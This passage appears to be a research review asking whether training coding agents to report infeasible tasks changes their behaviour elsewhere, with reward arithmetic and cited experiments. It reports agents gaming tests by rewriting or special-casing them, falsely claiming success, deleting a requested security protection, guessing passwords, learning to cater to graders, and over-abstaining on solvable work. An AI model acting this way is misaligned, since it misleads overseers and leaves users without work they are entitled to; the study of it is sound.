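# Whether training coding agents to report infeasible tasks changes their behaviour beyond coding

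## What the training rewards and what it might teach

A coding agent is a language model that carries out software tasks on a computer by reading code, editing files and running commands. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Some of the tasks have no honest solution, because the tests contradict the instructions, for example, or a necessary tool is missing. If agents are rewarded only for passing tests, they can score on these tasks only by cheating. Some developers have begun to reward agents for saying that such a task cannot be done. OpenAI did this when training GPT-5, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

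Rewarding a coding agent for reporting infeasible tasks could teach it several things. It might become more honest in general, or quicker to give up in general. The change might be limited to coding, or the model might only get better at working out what a grader rewards. No published experiment seems to have trained the habit in coding alone and then tested for it in other kinds of task, so any answer has to rely on theory and related evidence.

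### How an agent learns from tests

Training tasks are usually built from changes that human programmers made to public projects. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a typical pipeline, which starts from a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub and the written issue that prompted it. Software separates the fix from its accompanying tests, then restores the project to its earlier, faulty state inside a container, a sealed copy of the computing environment. The agent gets the issue and the faulty code. A script later runs the tests, and its pass or fail result is the reward. The pipeline keeps a script only if it fails on the faulty code and passes on the human fix. In *Train What You Deploy* (2026), the final check enters the sandbox only after the agent has exited, so that the agent never sees it.

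A common training method runs several attempts at the same task and compares each score with the group's average. It makes attempts that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If an agent makes eight attempts at an infeasible task and all fail, every score equals the average and the agent learns nothing. If one attempt passes by rigging the tests and the rest fail, it scores 1 against an average of one eighth, and training makes rigging more likely. An attempt in that group that stopped and explained why the task is infeasible scores 0, the same as a botched patch, so training makes both less likely.

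### Tasks with no honest solution

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) treats a coding task as a description, a codebase and a set of tests, and calls it conflicted when no implementation can satisfy both the description and the tests. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) covers more cases. It calls a task feasible when its requirements and environment support a warranted completion, so a missing prerequisite or a hopelessly vague request also makes a task infeasible. One of its examples asks an agent to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. The paper also separates the feasibility of the task from the success of the agent, since an agent can fail at a feasible task because it lacks the skill.

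*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates infeasible tasks by altering the tests in existing coding benchmarks. In one task, a function must count certain integers between 10 and 20. The correct answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Other alterations add a second test that contradicts the first, so no program could pass both without a trick.

Many more infeasible tasks arise by accident. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from a widely used benchmark built from GitHub issues. OpenAI's o3 model had not solved these problems consistently, and engineers found that 59.4% of them had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible. One problem asks for type hints to appear in diagrams, but its tests import a function named `get_annotation` that the description never mentions.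 An agent that happened to choose that name could pass, but nothing in the task suggests it, and because the tests are hidden, the agent has no contradiction to report. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, is broken, although that figure includes tasks with tests so lax that incomplete work passes. Training sets have similar faults. *Train What You Deploy* reports that 6.9% of the tasks in one collection were invalid, and most of those failed a check of their own starting state.

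An agent stuck on an infeasible task can game the tests, leave the work undone and claim success, or report the problem. Zhong and colleagues found agents gaming tests by rewriting the failing test, writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected value, counting calls so as to answer the same question differently the second time, and building objects that compare as equal to anything. OpenAI says o3 sometimes claimed success on work it had left undone. Gaming and misleading claims often occur together. In a case that Biyani and Dvijotham describe, an agent faced with a corrupted test deleted a security protection that the task had explicitly asked for, then reported, accurately but misleadingly, that all tests passed.

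These behaviours are not rare. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the SWE-bench tasks to which Zhong and colleagues had added contradictory tests, even though the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. When they gave it a phrase that would end the run and hand the task to a human, the rate fell to 9%. The same change cut o3's rate from 49% to 12% but affected Claude Opus 4.1 much less. The problem persists in a more capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), which Biyani and Dvijotham report cheated 81% of the time on their own conflicted version of SWE-bench. It also occurs during training. Agents in *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, edited test files in between 2.4% and 19.4% of cases before its developers added defences.

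### What an abort reward changes

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe how grading can reward guessing in question answering. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scores 0, then any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unlikely it is. They list SWE-bench among the benchmarks that grade this way. Rewards with partial credit can have the same problem. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains tool-using agents to recover from failures, gives up to 1 for a completed task and up to 0.3 for taking some of the required actions, but has no positive term for stopping correctly.

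An abort reward rewards an agent for reporting that a task is infeasible. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for correctly reporting an infeasible task or genuinely solving a feasible one, and 0 otherwise. It solves half of the feasible tasks it attempts. Partway through a task, it estimates the probability that the task is infeasible as q. The expected reward is q for reporting and (1 − q) × ½ for continuing, since the task must be feasible and the attempt must succeed. Reporting therefore has the higher expected reward when q is above ⅓. At q = 0.4, the expected reward is 0.4 for reporting and 0.3 for continuing.

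So the agent maximises its expected reward by declaring some tasks infeasible even though it thinks they are probably feasible. If it solves a share s of feasible tasks, it does better to declare a task infeasible whenever it puts the probability of infeasibility above s/(1 + s). This threshold is 47% for an agent that solves nine in ten feasible tasks and 9% for one that solves one in ten. A weak agent is therefore rewarded for calling a task impossible on slight suspicion, when the honest answer would be that the task is probably feasible but beyond its ability.

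Three details of the design matter a good deal here.

- The mix of tasks. If half the training tasks are infeasible, an agent that reports every time without looking earns 0.5 per task, against 0.25 for one that always tries. An agent that could tell the tasks apart perfectly would earn 0.75, so there is still something to gain from looking, but the lazy policy is already a good one.
- The price of a false abort. A penalty of 0.5 for reporting a feasible task raises the threshold in the example from one third to one half.
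- The payoff from gaming. If rigging the tests works half the time on infeasible tasks and nobody catches it, the threshold again rises to one half. If it always works, reporting never pays.

Kalai and colleagues propose that the grader state the threshold in the instructions, with a matching penalty for mistakes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has to learn the threshold from experience. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) analyses such thresholds formally and finds that over-rewarding one verdict led two code models to call about half of correct programs buggy.

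To reward only correct reports, the trainer must also know which tasks are infeasible. Repeated failure is a poor guide to this. The Qwen Team found that faulty tasks were much more common among those its model never solved, but some of the rest were just hard, and rewarding reports on those would reward giving up. Another model's judgement is also unreliable. In Biyani and Dvijotham's tests, a judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 39.8% of deliberately conflicted tasks as sound. Their own method, which tries to produce a machine-checked proof of the conflict, certified up to 51.1% of such tasks. If the trainer builds the obstacle on purpose, it is certain that the task is infeasible. However, constructed obstacles may resemble one another, and an agent could learn to recognise the resemblance instead of learning the general idea.

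### Four lessons that fit the same reward

The reward might teach broad honesty and restraint, so that in any kind of work the agent tells people what it has and hasn't accomplished and leaves alone anything they have put off limits. The reward might instead teach the agent to give up readily on all kinds of tasks, because it also reinforces stopping, and stopping takes less work than finding out whether a task is truly infeasible. Or the agent might learn a habit specific to coding, triggered by failing tests and missing packages, that doesn't affect how it handles a legal question or a travel booking.

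The remaining possibility is that the agent learns to cater to the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward seeking and treats it as a matter of degree. The model has some idea of what is scoring it, and its beliefs about what scores well guide its behaviour. Such an agent reports infeasible tasks because reports score well. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, it behaves exactly like an agent whose goal is to do what they intend. The tendency can also vary with context, and may be stronger on tasks that look like training than in ordinary chat.

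In the table, the four middle columns assume that the agent believes a grader is present.

| Lesson learned | Unsolvable coding task | Solvable coding task | Unsolvable task outside coding | Solvable task outside coding | Same tasks, no grader believed present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad honesty and restraint | Reports, without gaming first | Keeps working | Reports, without forbidden workarounds | Keeps working | No change, solvable or unsolvable |
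| General readiness to quit | Reports | More false aborts | Stops | More false aborts | No change: still quits both kinds |
| Coding-only habit | Reports | Keeps working | As before the training | As before the training | No change: reports only on unsolvable coding tasks |
| Catering to the grader | Reports, if it believes reports score | Works or quits, whichever it believes scores | Reports only if it believes that this grader pays for reports | Works or quits, whichever it believes scores | Reports on unsolvable tasks and effort on solvable ones may both change, in or out of coding |

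All four rows predict that the agent will report an unsolvable coding task, which is the behaviour the abort reward reinforces. More training of the same kind will therefore not distinguish between them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues more generally that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. Solvable tasks expose an agent that has learned to quit, and unsolvable tasks outside coding expose a habit limited to coding. Catering to the grader is harder to detect, because the test has to change what the agent believes about the grader without changing the task. The prediction for that row is also the least specific. Højmark and colleagues argue that nothing holds the behaviour in place when no grader is present, which implies that it may change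 but not in which direction.

The four can also mix. A model might become somewhat more honest in general and somewhat quicker to quit, or it might cater to the grader only in agentic work. The results of an experiment would then be an average of several rows.

### Reporting, restraint and persistence

"Honesty and restraint" covers several behaviours, and an agent can show one without the others. Reporting means telling the truth about the outcome, restraint means not taking forbidden or unintended actions, and persistence means continuing to work while an honest route to a solution remains open. An agent that guesses at an administrator password, fails, and then files an accurate report has shown reporting without restraint, and it would receive full reward if the reward depended only on the report. Another agent might show restraint by leaving the password alone, but fail to report the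 outcome by submitting an empty patch without saying so.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured these separately. They put twelve kinds of fault, such as a read-only source folder, into otherwise solvable repair tasks and marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know what the fault required. When only outside help could resolve the fault, agents had seen enough in 98.6% of runs, yet in 34.0% they continued until their 80 steps ran out. Adding a tool for escalating to a human cut that share to 6.7%. It also cut the share of runs in which the agent made an unsafe request after it had seen enough, such as guessing passwords or disabling tests, from 3.89% to 0.68%.

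Reporting and restraint seem to rise together in those averages, but not in every model. With the tool, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran out of steps 64.6 percentage points less often, but its rate of unsafe requests did not fall. GPT-5.6 Sol never ran out of steps even without the tool, and still made unsafe requests in 4.1% of runs. GPT-5.6 Terra became less persistent. On faults it could have recovered from or worked around, its rate of successful repairs fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, largely because it sometimes escalated when a retry would have cleared the fault. These results came from changing the tools and instructions, without any training, so they show that reporting, restraint and persistence can change separately, but not how a reward for aborting would affect them.

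### Why false aborts have to be counted

An agent that declares every task infeasible gets a perfect score on infeasible tasks. Milder over-reporting is harder to spot, because solvable tasks usually far outnumber infeasible ones. If 70 of 1,000 tasks are infeasible, close to the share in the training set above, an agent that reports 90% of the infeasible tasks makes 63 correct reports. If it also reports 1% of the feasible tasks, it adds about 9 wrong reports. If it reports 10% of them, it adds 93, and most of its reports are wrong, although its score on the infeasible tasks is unchanged.

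Chen, Hayashi and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they searched for a better harness (the prompts and control software around the model) without changing the model's weights. One search selected only for correct abstention on blocked tasks. On new customer-service tasks from a simulated shop, the resulting harness handled 8 of 32 blocked tasks correctly, the same as before, but the number of feasible tasks it solved fell from 19 of 32 to 9. A second search also gave credit for solving feasible tasks, and its harness solved 19 of them and handled 10 blocked ones correctly. Each task was run only once, so the gain of two blocked tasks means little, but the loss of ten feasible tasks is harder to attribute to chance.

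The agent never formally abstained on the feasible shop tasks under either harness. The harm from selecting for abstention appeared only as fewer tasks solved, so a test of an abort reward needs to count solved tasks as well as false aborts.

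## Theory of how a reward on one kind of task moves behaviour on others

A language model uses the same weights for every task, so training that changes its answer to one prompt also shifts its answers to others. Rewarding a model for aborting infeasible coding tasks might therefore cause it to abort solvable ones, or might change its behaviour on work unrelated to code. Bottman and Oblomkov derived the direction of such shifts for a small case in which a model chooses between two verdicts and the reward checks only one of them. They did not study infeasible tasks, but a reward for aborting gives the model a very similar choice.

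### How training on one item moves another

Suppose a model must say whether a Python function is correct or buggy. For each function, let h be the probability that the model answers BUGGY, and let x be the log-odds of that answer, which is the natural logarithm of h/(1 − h). Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The gradient of x lists, for each of the model's weights, how fast x changes as that weight increases.

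Training on one function moves the weights along that function's gradient. This changes another function in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their weight-by-weight products. In a model with only two weights, if function A had the gradient (2, 1), a step of size 0.1 would change the weights by 0.2 and 0.1, and the log-odds for A would rise by 0.5. The log-odds for function B, with gradient (1, 1), would rise by 0.3, even though the step was calculated from A's gradient alone. For function C, with gradient (−1, 2), the log-odds would stay the same because the effects of the two weight changes cancel. The same arithmetic applies to billions of weights, but it is a first-order approximation, so the steps must be small enough that the gradients stay nearly constant.

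How hard each function pushes depends on the reward. Bottman and Oblomkov train with GRPO, the group-average method described earlier. For a group of n attempts, they show that the expected push toward BUGGY is

(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (expected reward for BUGGY − expected reward for CORRECT).

The middle factor is largest when h is one half and is zero when the model always gives the same verdict, because there are then no differing verdicts to compare. With eight attempts and a reward gap of 0.2, the push is 0.35 for a function on which the model is evenly split, and about 0.014 for one it calls BUGGY 99% of the time.

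### When the honest verdict gains ground

In the code experiment, the answer CORRECT receives a reward of b, whether or not it is true. This imitates a common situation, since passing tests cannot prove that a program has no bugs. The answer BUGGY receives a reward of r, but only with a counterexample, an input on which the function gives a wrong result. On a buggy function, CORRECT is therefore a bluff that always receives b. An honest attempt produces a valid counterexample with probability p, so its average reward is pr. If all the functions were buggy, honesty would increase when pr/b was above 1.

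Correct functions complicate this. On them CORRECT is the right answer and BUGGY earns nothing, so training pushes toward CORRECT. Because the gradients for the two kinds of function resemble each other, the push carries over to buggy functions. For a buggy function outside the current batch, the total push toward BUGGY has the sign of

W_t(p̃r − b) − sW_o c.

The symbols have these meanings:

- W_t is the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy functions, which Bottman and Oblomkov call the class at stake, and W_o is the same sum over the correct ones, the other class. Each sum measures how much of its class still draws both verdicts.
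- p̃ is the average of p over the buggy functions, weighted by h(1 − h), so functions that always draw the same verdict count for nothing.
- c is how much more the right verdict pays than the wrong one on the correct functions. In the code experiment it equals b.
- s is the coupling between the classes, the average inner product between a buggy and a correct function divided by the average between two buggy ones. At 0 the verdicts on the two classes move independently, and at 1 they move together.

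Dividing by W_t b gives the condition for honesty to rise:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = sW_o c/(W_t b).

κ is the extra margin required for the honest verdict because of the pull from the other class. Bottman and Oblomkov measured s at 0.89, κ at 0.92 and p̃ at 0.67 in a coding model with 3 billion parameters before reinforcement learning. With b set to 0.3, the reward for a valid counterexample would have to exceed about 0.86 for honesty to rise from the first step, compared with about 0.45 without the correct functions.

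### The dip, the race and the ceiling

Both p̃ and κ change during training. To follow them closely, Bottman and Oblomkov ran most of their experiments on Datalog, a simple logic language. Each problem gives some facts and if-then rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. The model gets a reward of b for answering DERIVABLE, even without a valid proof. It gets r for answering UNDERIVABLE if it also gives a valid list of everything that does follow. They also trained two code models and used an abstention reward to train a model on grade-school math.

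Whether pr/b was above or below 1, with p measured before reinforcement learning, predicted the outcomes quite well. A run counts as collapsed if the model ends up giving the honest verdict on at most 20% of the held-out items that call for it, and as surviving if it does so on at least 60%. Across seven combinations of task and model, no run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. In six of the combinations, one payoff ratio was low enough for collapse and another was high enough for survival. The interval between the two contains 1 in four cases and lies slightly below it in the other two, although several intervals are wide and many of their endpoints rest on a single run.

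The early dip appears in runs with ratios just above 1. At the start, the model still gives both verdicts on many items of the other class, so κ is large and honesty falls. Once the model settles on the right answer for those items, κ shrinks and honesty can recover. On the easier Datalog problems, runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% honest to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%. The dip was far deeper on code. At 1.25, the 3-billion-parameter coder went from recognising 66% of buggy programs to none, and had recovered only to 39% when training stopped. An evaluation partway through such a run would suggest that the reward had failed.

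When the ratio is just below 1, bluffing earns more reward, but the model may get better at honest attempts before they disappear. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov built a control, which they call a lottery, that rewards the honest verdict at random, as often as the untrained model would have earned it, so improvement brings no extra reward. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs with the real checker, but collapsed to 1% or less in all four lottery runs. The success rate of honest attempts had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87 in the checked runs, enough to lift the ratio above 1. At a ratio of 0.80, the checked runs collapsed too. Starting with a generous reward and cutting it later also helped. On harder problems, a model first trained with rewards only for valid certificates stayed at least 67% honest in three runs, at a reward level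 where the original model fell to between 4% and 15%.

The ceiling matters most for abort rewards. Just as training on correct programs pulls the model toward calling buggy ones correct, a large payment for finding bugs pulls it toward calling correct programs buggy. The ceiling is the ratio at which this spillover becomes stronger than the correct programs' own pull:

p̃r/b = 1 + W_o c/(s′W_t b),

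where s′ is the coupling in the other direction. From the couplings, Bottman and Oblomkov put it near pr/b = 2.2 for both code models. They then trained each model once on either side.

| Payoff ratio pr/b | Coder: buggy programs caught | Coder: correct programs called correct | Phi-3.5-mini: buggy programs caught | Phi-3.5-mini: correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
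| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

Anyone who looked only at the buggy programs would pick the ratio of 3. On code, the early dip also disappears at a ratio of about 2.1, very close to the ceiling, so hardly any payoff raises honesty from the start without spreading the verdict too far.

Taking the correct programs out of training avoids the dip but has a much worse effect. When the coder was trained only on buggy programs, at a ratio of 1.25, it caught all of them by step 20, but by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy. The equivalent for coding agents would be training only on infeasible tasks.

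Behaviour spread similarly in the math experiment, which used a different reward. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −λ. The model started out right on about 70% of the problems it answered, which puts the break-even penalty at 0.70/0.30, or about 2.34. At a quarter of the break-even penalty, the models from two runs abstained on 1% and 3% of new problems, against 2% before training. At four times the break-even penalty, both abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight of its tries. Answering had the higher expected reward on those problems, so the models were carrying over abstention they had learned from other problems.

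### Which role an infeasibility report plays

The cautious-sounding answer has opposite roles in these experiments, so it would be easy to apply them to abort rewards wrongly. In the code task, BUGGY is the option that has to pass a check, whereas in the math task "I don't know" needs no check and an answer has to be right to earn a reward. An infeasibility report can play either role, depending on how the trainer rewards it. The last two rows below are an inference from the first two, since none of these experiments included training on infeasible tasks.

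| Setting | Pays without a genuine check | Pays only if a check accepts it | Result of a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code verdicts | CORRECT | BUGGY with a counterexample | Bluffing about buggy programs |
| Math with abstention | "I don't know" | A numerical answer | Giving up on solvable problems |
| Infeasibility reports with a checker | A rigged solution that passes the tests | The report | Test gaming on infeasible tasks |
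| Infeasibility reports without a checker | The report | A solution that passes the tests | False aborts on feasible tasks |

A trainer who built the obstacle knows which tasks are infeasible and can check reports against that knowledge. Infeasible tasks are then the class at stake, and b is the average reward for rigging the tests. The analogy with counterexamples is loose because, when reports are checked only against a label, any report on an infeasible task is accepted, even a lucky guess. So p is 1, and there is no skill for the training to improve. If the agent also had to give a reason that a program could confirm, p would be lower but could rise with practice. For example, a reward that relied on Biyani and Dvijotham's proof method would start with p no higher than about one half.

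If the trainer rewards every report, the two kinds of task switch roles. Behaviour on feasible tasks is now at risk, because training on infeasible ones pushes the agent toward quitting. Suppose any report earns 0.3, a genuine solution earns 1, rigging earns nothing and the agent solves half of the feasible tasks it tries. Trying a feasible task then earns 0.5 on average and quitting earns 0.3, a ratio of 1.67. If half the training tasks are infeasible, the agent is equally undecided between trying and quitting on both kinds, and the coupling is 0.9, then 1 + κ is 1.9. This exceeds the ratio, so the agent starts to drift toward quitting feasible tasks, even though trying them earns more. If only 5% of the training tasks are infeasible, 1 + κ is about 1.05 and the agent drifts toward trying feasible tasks.

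Checking the reports does not remove the problem, because the ceiling still applies. The earlier agent solves half of the feasible tasks and earns 1 for a correct report or a genuine solution. If both couplings were exactly 1, training would push the agent equally on every task, and it would push towards reporting once infeasible tasks made up more than a third of the undecided ones. One third was also that agent's threshold for a single task, but here it is a threshold for the composition of the training set. With a coupling of 0.9, the threshold is about 36%, and also deducting 0.5 for a false abort raises it to a little over half.

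These sums describe only the first steps of training. Once the agent settles on reporting the infeasible tasks, their influence on training fades and its performance on the feasible ones can recover. Something like this happened to the coder at the ratio of 3, which called only 13% of correct programs correct at step 30 but 45% at step 100.

### Carrying the training rate into new work

A coupling near 1 means that training shifts the log-odds of a verdict by roughly the same amount on every item, as if the model had a single shared bias. A base rate also enters Bayes' rule as a constant added to the log-odds. An agent could therefore learn the share of infeasible tasks in its training set and act as if that share held everywhere.

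Suppose a warning sign, such as a test that still fails after several sensible fixes, appears on 80% of infeasible tasks and 40% of feasible ones. It is twice as common on infeasible tasks, so seeing it doubles the odds that the task is infeasible. If half of the training tasks are infeasible, the odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 2/3. In new work where 5% of tasks are infeasible, the odds rise from 5:95 to 10:95, a probability of about 10%.

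The agent with the one-third threshold, which solves half of its feasible tasks, should report a task when the chance that it is infeasible is 2/3 and keep working when the chance is 10%. If it instead learned to report whenever it saw the sign, it would do well in training and badly afterwards. Of 1,000 new tasks, 50 would be infeasible, and the sign would appear in 40 of those and in 380 of the feasible ones. The agent would correctly report 40 tasks and wrongly abort 380, including about 190 that it could have solved, even if it had not become dishonest or lazy.

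Strong evidence stays more reliable when infeasible tasks are rarer than in training. Suppose the agent finds a direct contradiction between a test and the specification, and such contradictions are 100 times as common on infeasible tasks as on feasible ones. The probability that the task is infeasible is then 99% at the training rate and still 84% at the lower rate. This gives trainers a reason to reward a confirmed explanation and not just a correct guess that something is wrong.

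### Why varied training favours general strategies

A reward might also change habits that nobody scored. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the change in an average trait to the trait's covariance with reproductive success. The paper replaces reproductive success with reward. It first uses a toy policy whose reward depends on the hidden quality of each action, and gives the actions a trait that the reward ignores. The trait becomes more common when it correlates positively with quality and rarer when it correlates negatively, although the reward function is the same in every run.

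Many behaviours could correlate with successfully reporting an infeasible task. If the agents that report infeasible tasks also tend to stop early, training will favour stopping early as well. If they tend to inspect the tests before editing anything, that habit will also become more common. The side effects depend on which attempts happen to score well in the training set, so two developers who use the same abort reward could get different ones.

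The more kinds of task a training set contains, the more training favours strategies that work on all of them over tricks that work on only one. If training divides 10,000 updates evenly among ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets about 1,000 useful updates, while a strategy that works on all of them can gain from all 10,000. With a hundred kinds of task, the trick gets only about 100. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, Ding (2026) found this pattern in training without labels, where individual problems sharpen more slowly as their number grows, while a direction they share grows at a rate that does not depend on the number.

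Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns this kind of reasoning into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward seeking. An earlier toy model, in the post *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result. In that model, reward seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided that the training is diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diversity it needs, and this relationship is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

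This makes varying the training tasks look like a less simple remedy for the effects of an abort reward. Training on missing packages alone would probably favour a response specific to missing packages. Adding contradictory tests, absent files and vague requests would favour any behaviour that handles all of them, including both honest reporting and working out what the grader rewards. Variety may therefore weaken the coding-only habit without determining whether the model learns to be honest or to cater to the grader. A commenter on *Physics of RL* similarly notes that arithmetic probably generalises well across environments too, and it is not reward seeking.

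A general strategy gains this advantage only if the updates behind it transfer from one environment to another. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that when a developer alternates between training objectives, whether training favours a generalist or a conditional policy, which changes its behaviour with the context, depends partly on how easily the model can tell the environments apart. A coding sandbox, with its file paths and test logs, is easy to distinguish from a conversation about a lease. If infeasibility reports are rewarded only in the sandbox, a conditional policy could earn the full reward.

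### How far the theory reaches

The couplings that make the spillover so strong are between nearly identical items. Bottman and Oblomkov made their buggy programs by changing a single place in correct ones, and the model answered all of them with the same pair of words. We can't infer from a coupling of 0.9 between such similar programs how strongly a broken build is coupled to an impossible travel booking, and that coupling could be close to zero. The paper mentions a finding by Zhu and colleagues (2026) that reinforcement learning updates can be nearly orthogonal across tasks, meaning their inner products are close to zero, but those measurements covered whole updates rather than a single shared verdict.

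The condition also averages the inner products within each class and between classes. This is reasonable when the items are all short Python functions, but less so for "tasks outside coding", which vary much more. An average coupling of 0.05 could mean that coding reports slightly affect everything, or that they strongly affect database work and don't affect medical questions. The coupling with some kinds of task could even be negative.

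The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 30 to 200 steps, and each code result comes from a single run. The code and Datalog models state their verdict at the start of the answer, so the analysis can treat it as one binary choice. But a coding agent may run fifty commands before deciding to report, and training also changes how it investigates before that point. Many implementations of GRPO divide scores by the spread within each group. Bottman and Oblomkov left out this step. They calculate that including it would have moved the Datalog threshold from about 1 to 0.77, but did not train a model to confirm this.

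The effects of small steps also cannot be added up reliably over a long training run, because the gradients change. Bottman and Oblomkov describe a test by Wang and colleagues (2026) of first-order forecasts for edits to a reward model. The forecasts ranked a set of controlled edits correctly over the first 30 steps, but the order had reversed by step 200. A developer could measure the coupling between coding reports and, say, legal ones before training, but the result would be much more informative about the first few updates than about the finished model.

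Broader theories of generalisation are still at an early stage. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) write that the field lacks a principled understanding of how training history carries over. To study this, they trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They emphasise the role of salient features. If agents are rewarded for aborting tasks only in coding, the most salient feature might be a log of failing tests, which most other work does not have.

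People have also tried to forecast directly how training one trait in a language model affects others. megasilverfist (2026), in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, reports a forecasting contest based on a large fine-tuning experiment. A research group had trained models to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies and measured the effect on all 24. Entrants supplied predictions or wrote down a theory, which a Claude model turned into predictions. Scores were rank correlations, where 0 meant no information and the highest possible score was about 0.85. When blank predictions counted as no effect, the best entry, based on human psychology, scored 0.30, and the lowest scored 0.19. The entries therefore predicted only a modest part of what training one tendency did to the others. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and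 the effects of reinforcement learning might be easier or harder to predict.

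## Experiments that train abstention in one domain and test it in another

The closest controlled experiments come from question answering. Several groups have rewarded a model for saying "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, mostly in one subject, and then tested it in others. An unanswerable question resembles an infeasible task because the honest response to both is to stop and say why. But a model answering a question can't rig tests or guess passwords, so these experiments can show whether reporting and false aborts spread, but not whether restraint does.

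### From unanswerable math to unanswerable facts

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, started with about 40,000 competition math problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some of them so that they had no answer. A rewrite could delete a necessary condition, make it vague or impossible, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question itself. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, which leaves an average of 35 7/17. The list must run from 1 to 69, and the erased number must be 7. If the problem doesn't say that the numbers start from 1, the list could also run from 27 to 44 with 37 erased, so there is no single answer, but a model trained in the ordinary way answered 37.

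The experiment used three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each was trained with 200 steps of reinforcement learning, once on ordinary problems and once on a mixture in which 10% were unanswerable. Every question in the mixture ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. A response scored 1 if it correctly answered an answerable problem or said "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. This is the rule from the worked example of an abort reward, so it also biases models towards abstaining on questions that are probably answerable.

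Each cell in the table gives the result after ordinary training, followed by the result after training on the mixture.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained: unanswerable word problems | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 79% |
| Abstained: unanswerable competition problems | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 75% |
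| Abstained: unanswerable factual questions | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 16% → 35% | 1% → 70% |
| Correct: grade-school math (GSM8K) | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 80% → 80% | 83% → 79% |
| Correct: harder math (MATH-500) | 70% → 70% | 72% → 72% | 70% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Correct: competition math (AMC23) | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 57% → 47% | 15% → 12% |

The factual questions come from the SelfAware collection and include "where are all aliens located?" Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on them rose from 9% to 99%, although they have little to do with math. Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. Accuracy fell modestly. The model's drop from 57% to 50% on AMC23 could be due to chance, even though the score averages eight runs, because it amounts to about three of only 40 problems. Its drop from 90% to 85% on GSM8K is harder to attribute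 to chance, because it amounts to about 66 of 1,320 problems.

The small math model is the exception. It barely changed on unanswerable math, which it had trained on, yet its abstention on factual questions rose from 16% to 35%. If it had learned to notice missing information, its abstention should have risen more on math. A general shift towards abstaining would explain the pattern better. The rise from 16% to 35% is an increase of about 1 in log-odds, which would raise a 1% rate only to about 3%.

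The result also depends on the share of unanswerable problems in the training data. With 1%, abstention hardly changed. With 30%, the small model abstained on about 90% of unanswerable questions, averaged over the three test sets, so it must have abstained on at least about 70% of the factual ones. It could therefore learn to abstain and do so outside math. With 50%, however, average math accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

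Some of the training labels were wrong. Two of the researchers checked 300 of o3-mini's rewritten problems by hand and judged about 87% to be properly unanswerable. If the rest of the training set was similar, models were sometimes rewarded for giving up on problems they could have solved. Trainers face the same difficulty when they label infeasible coding tasks.

### What a score of 99% leaves open

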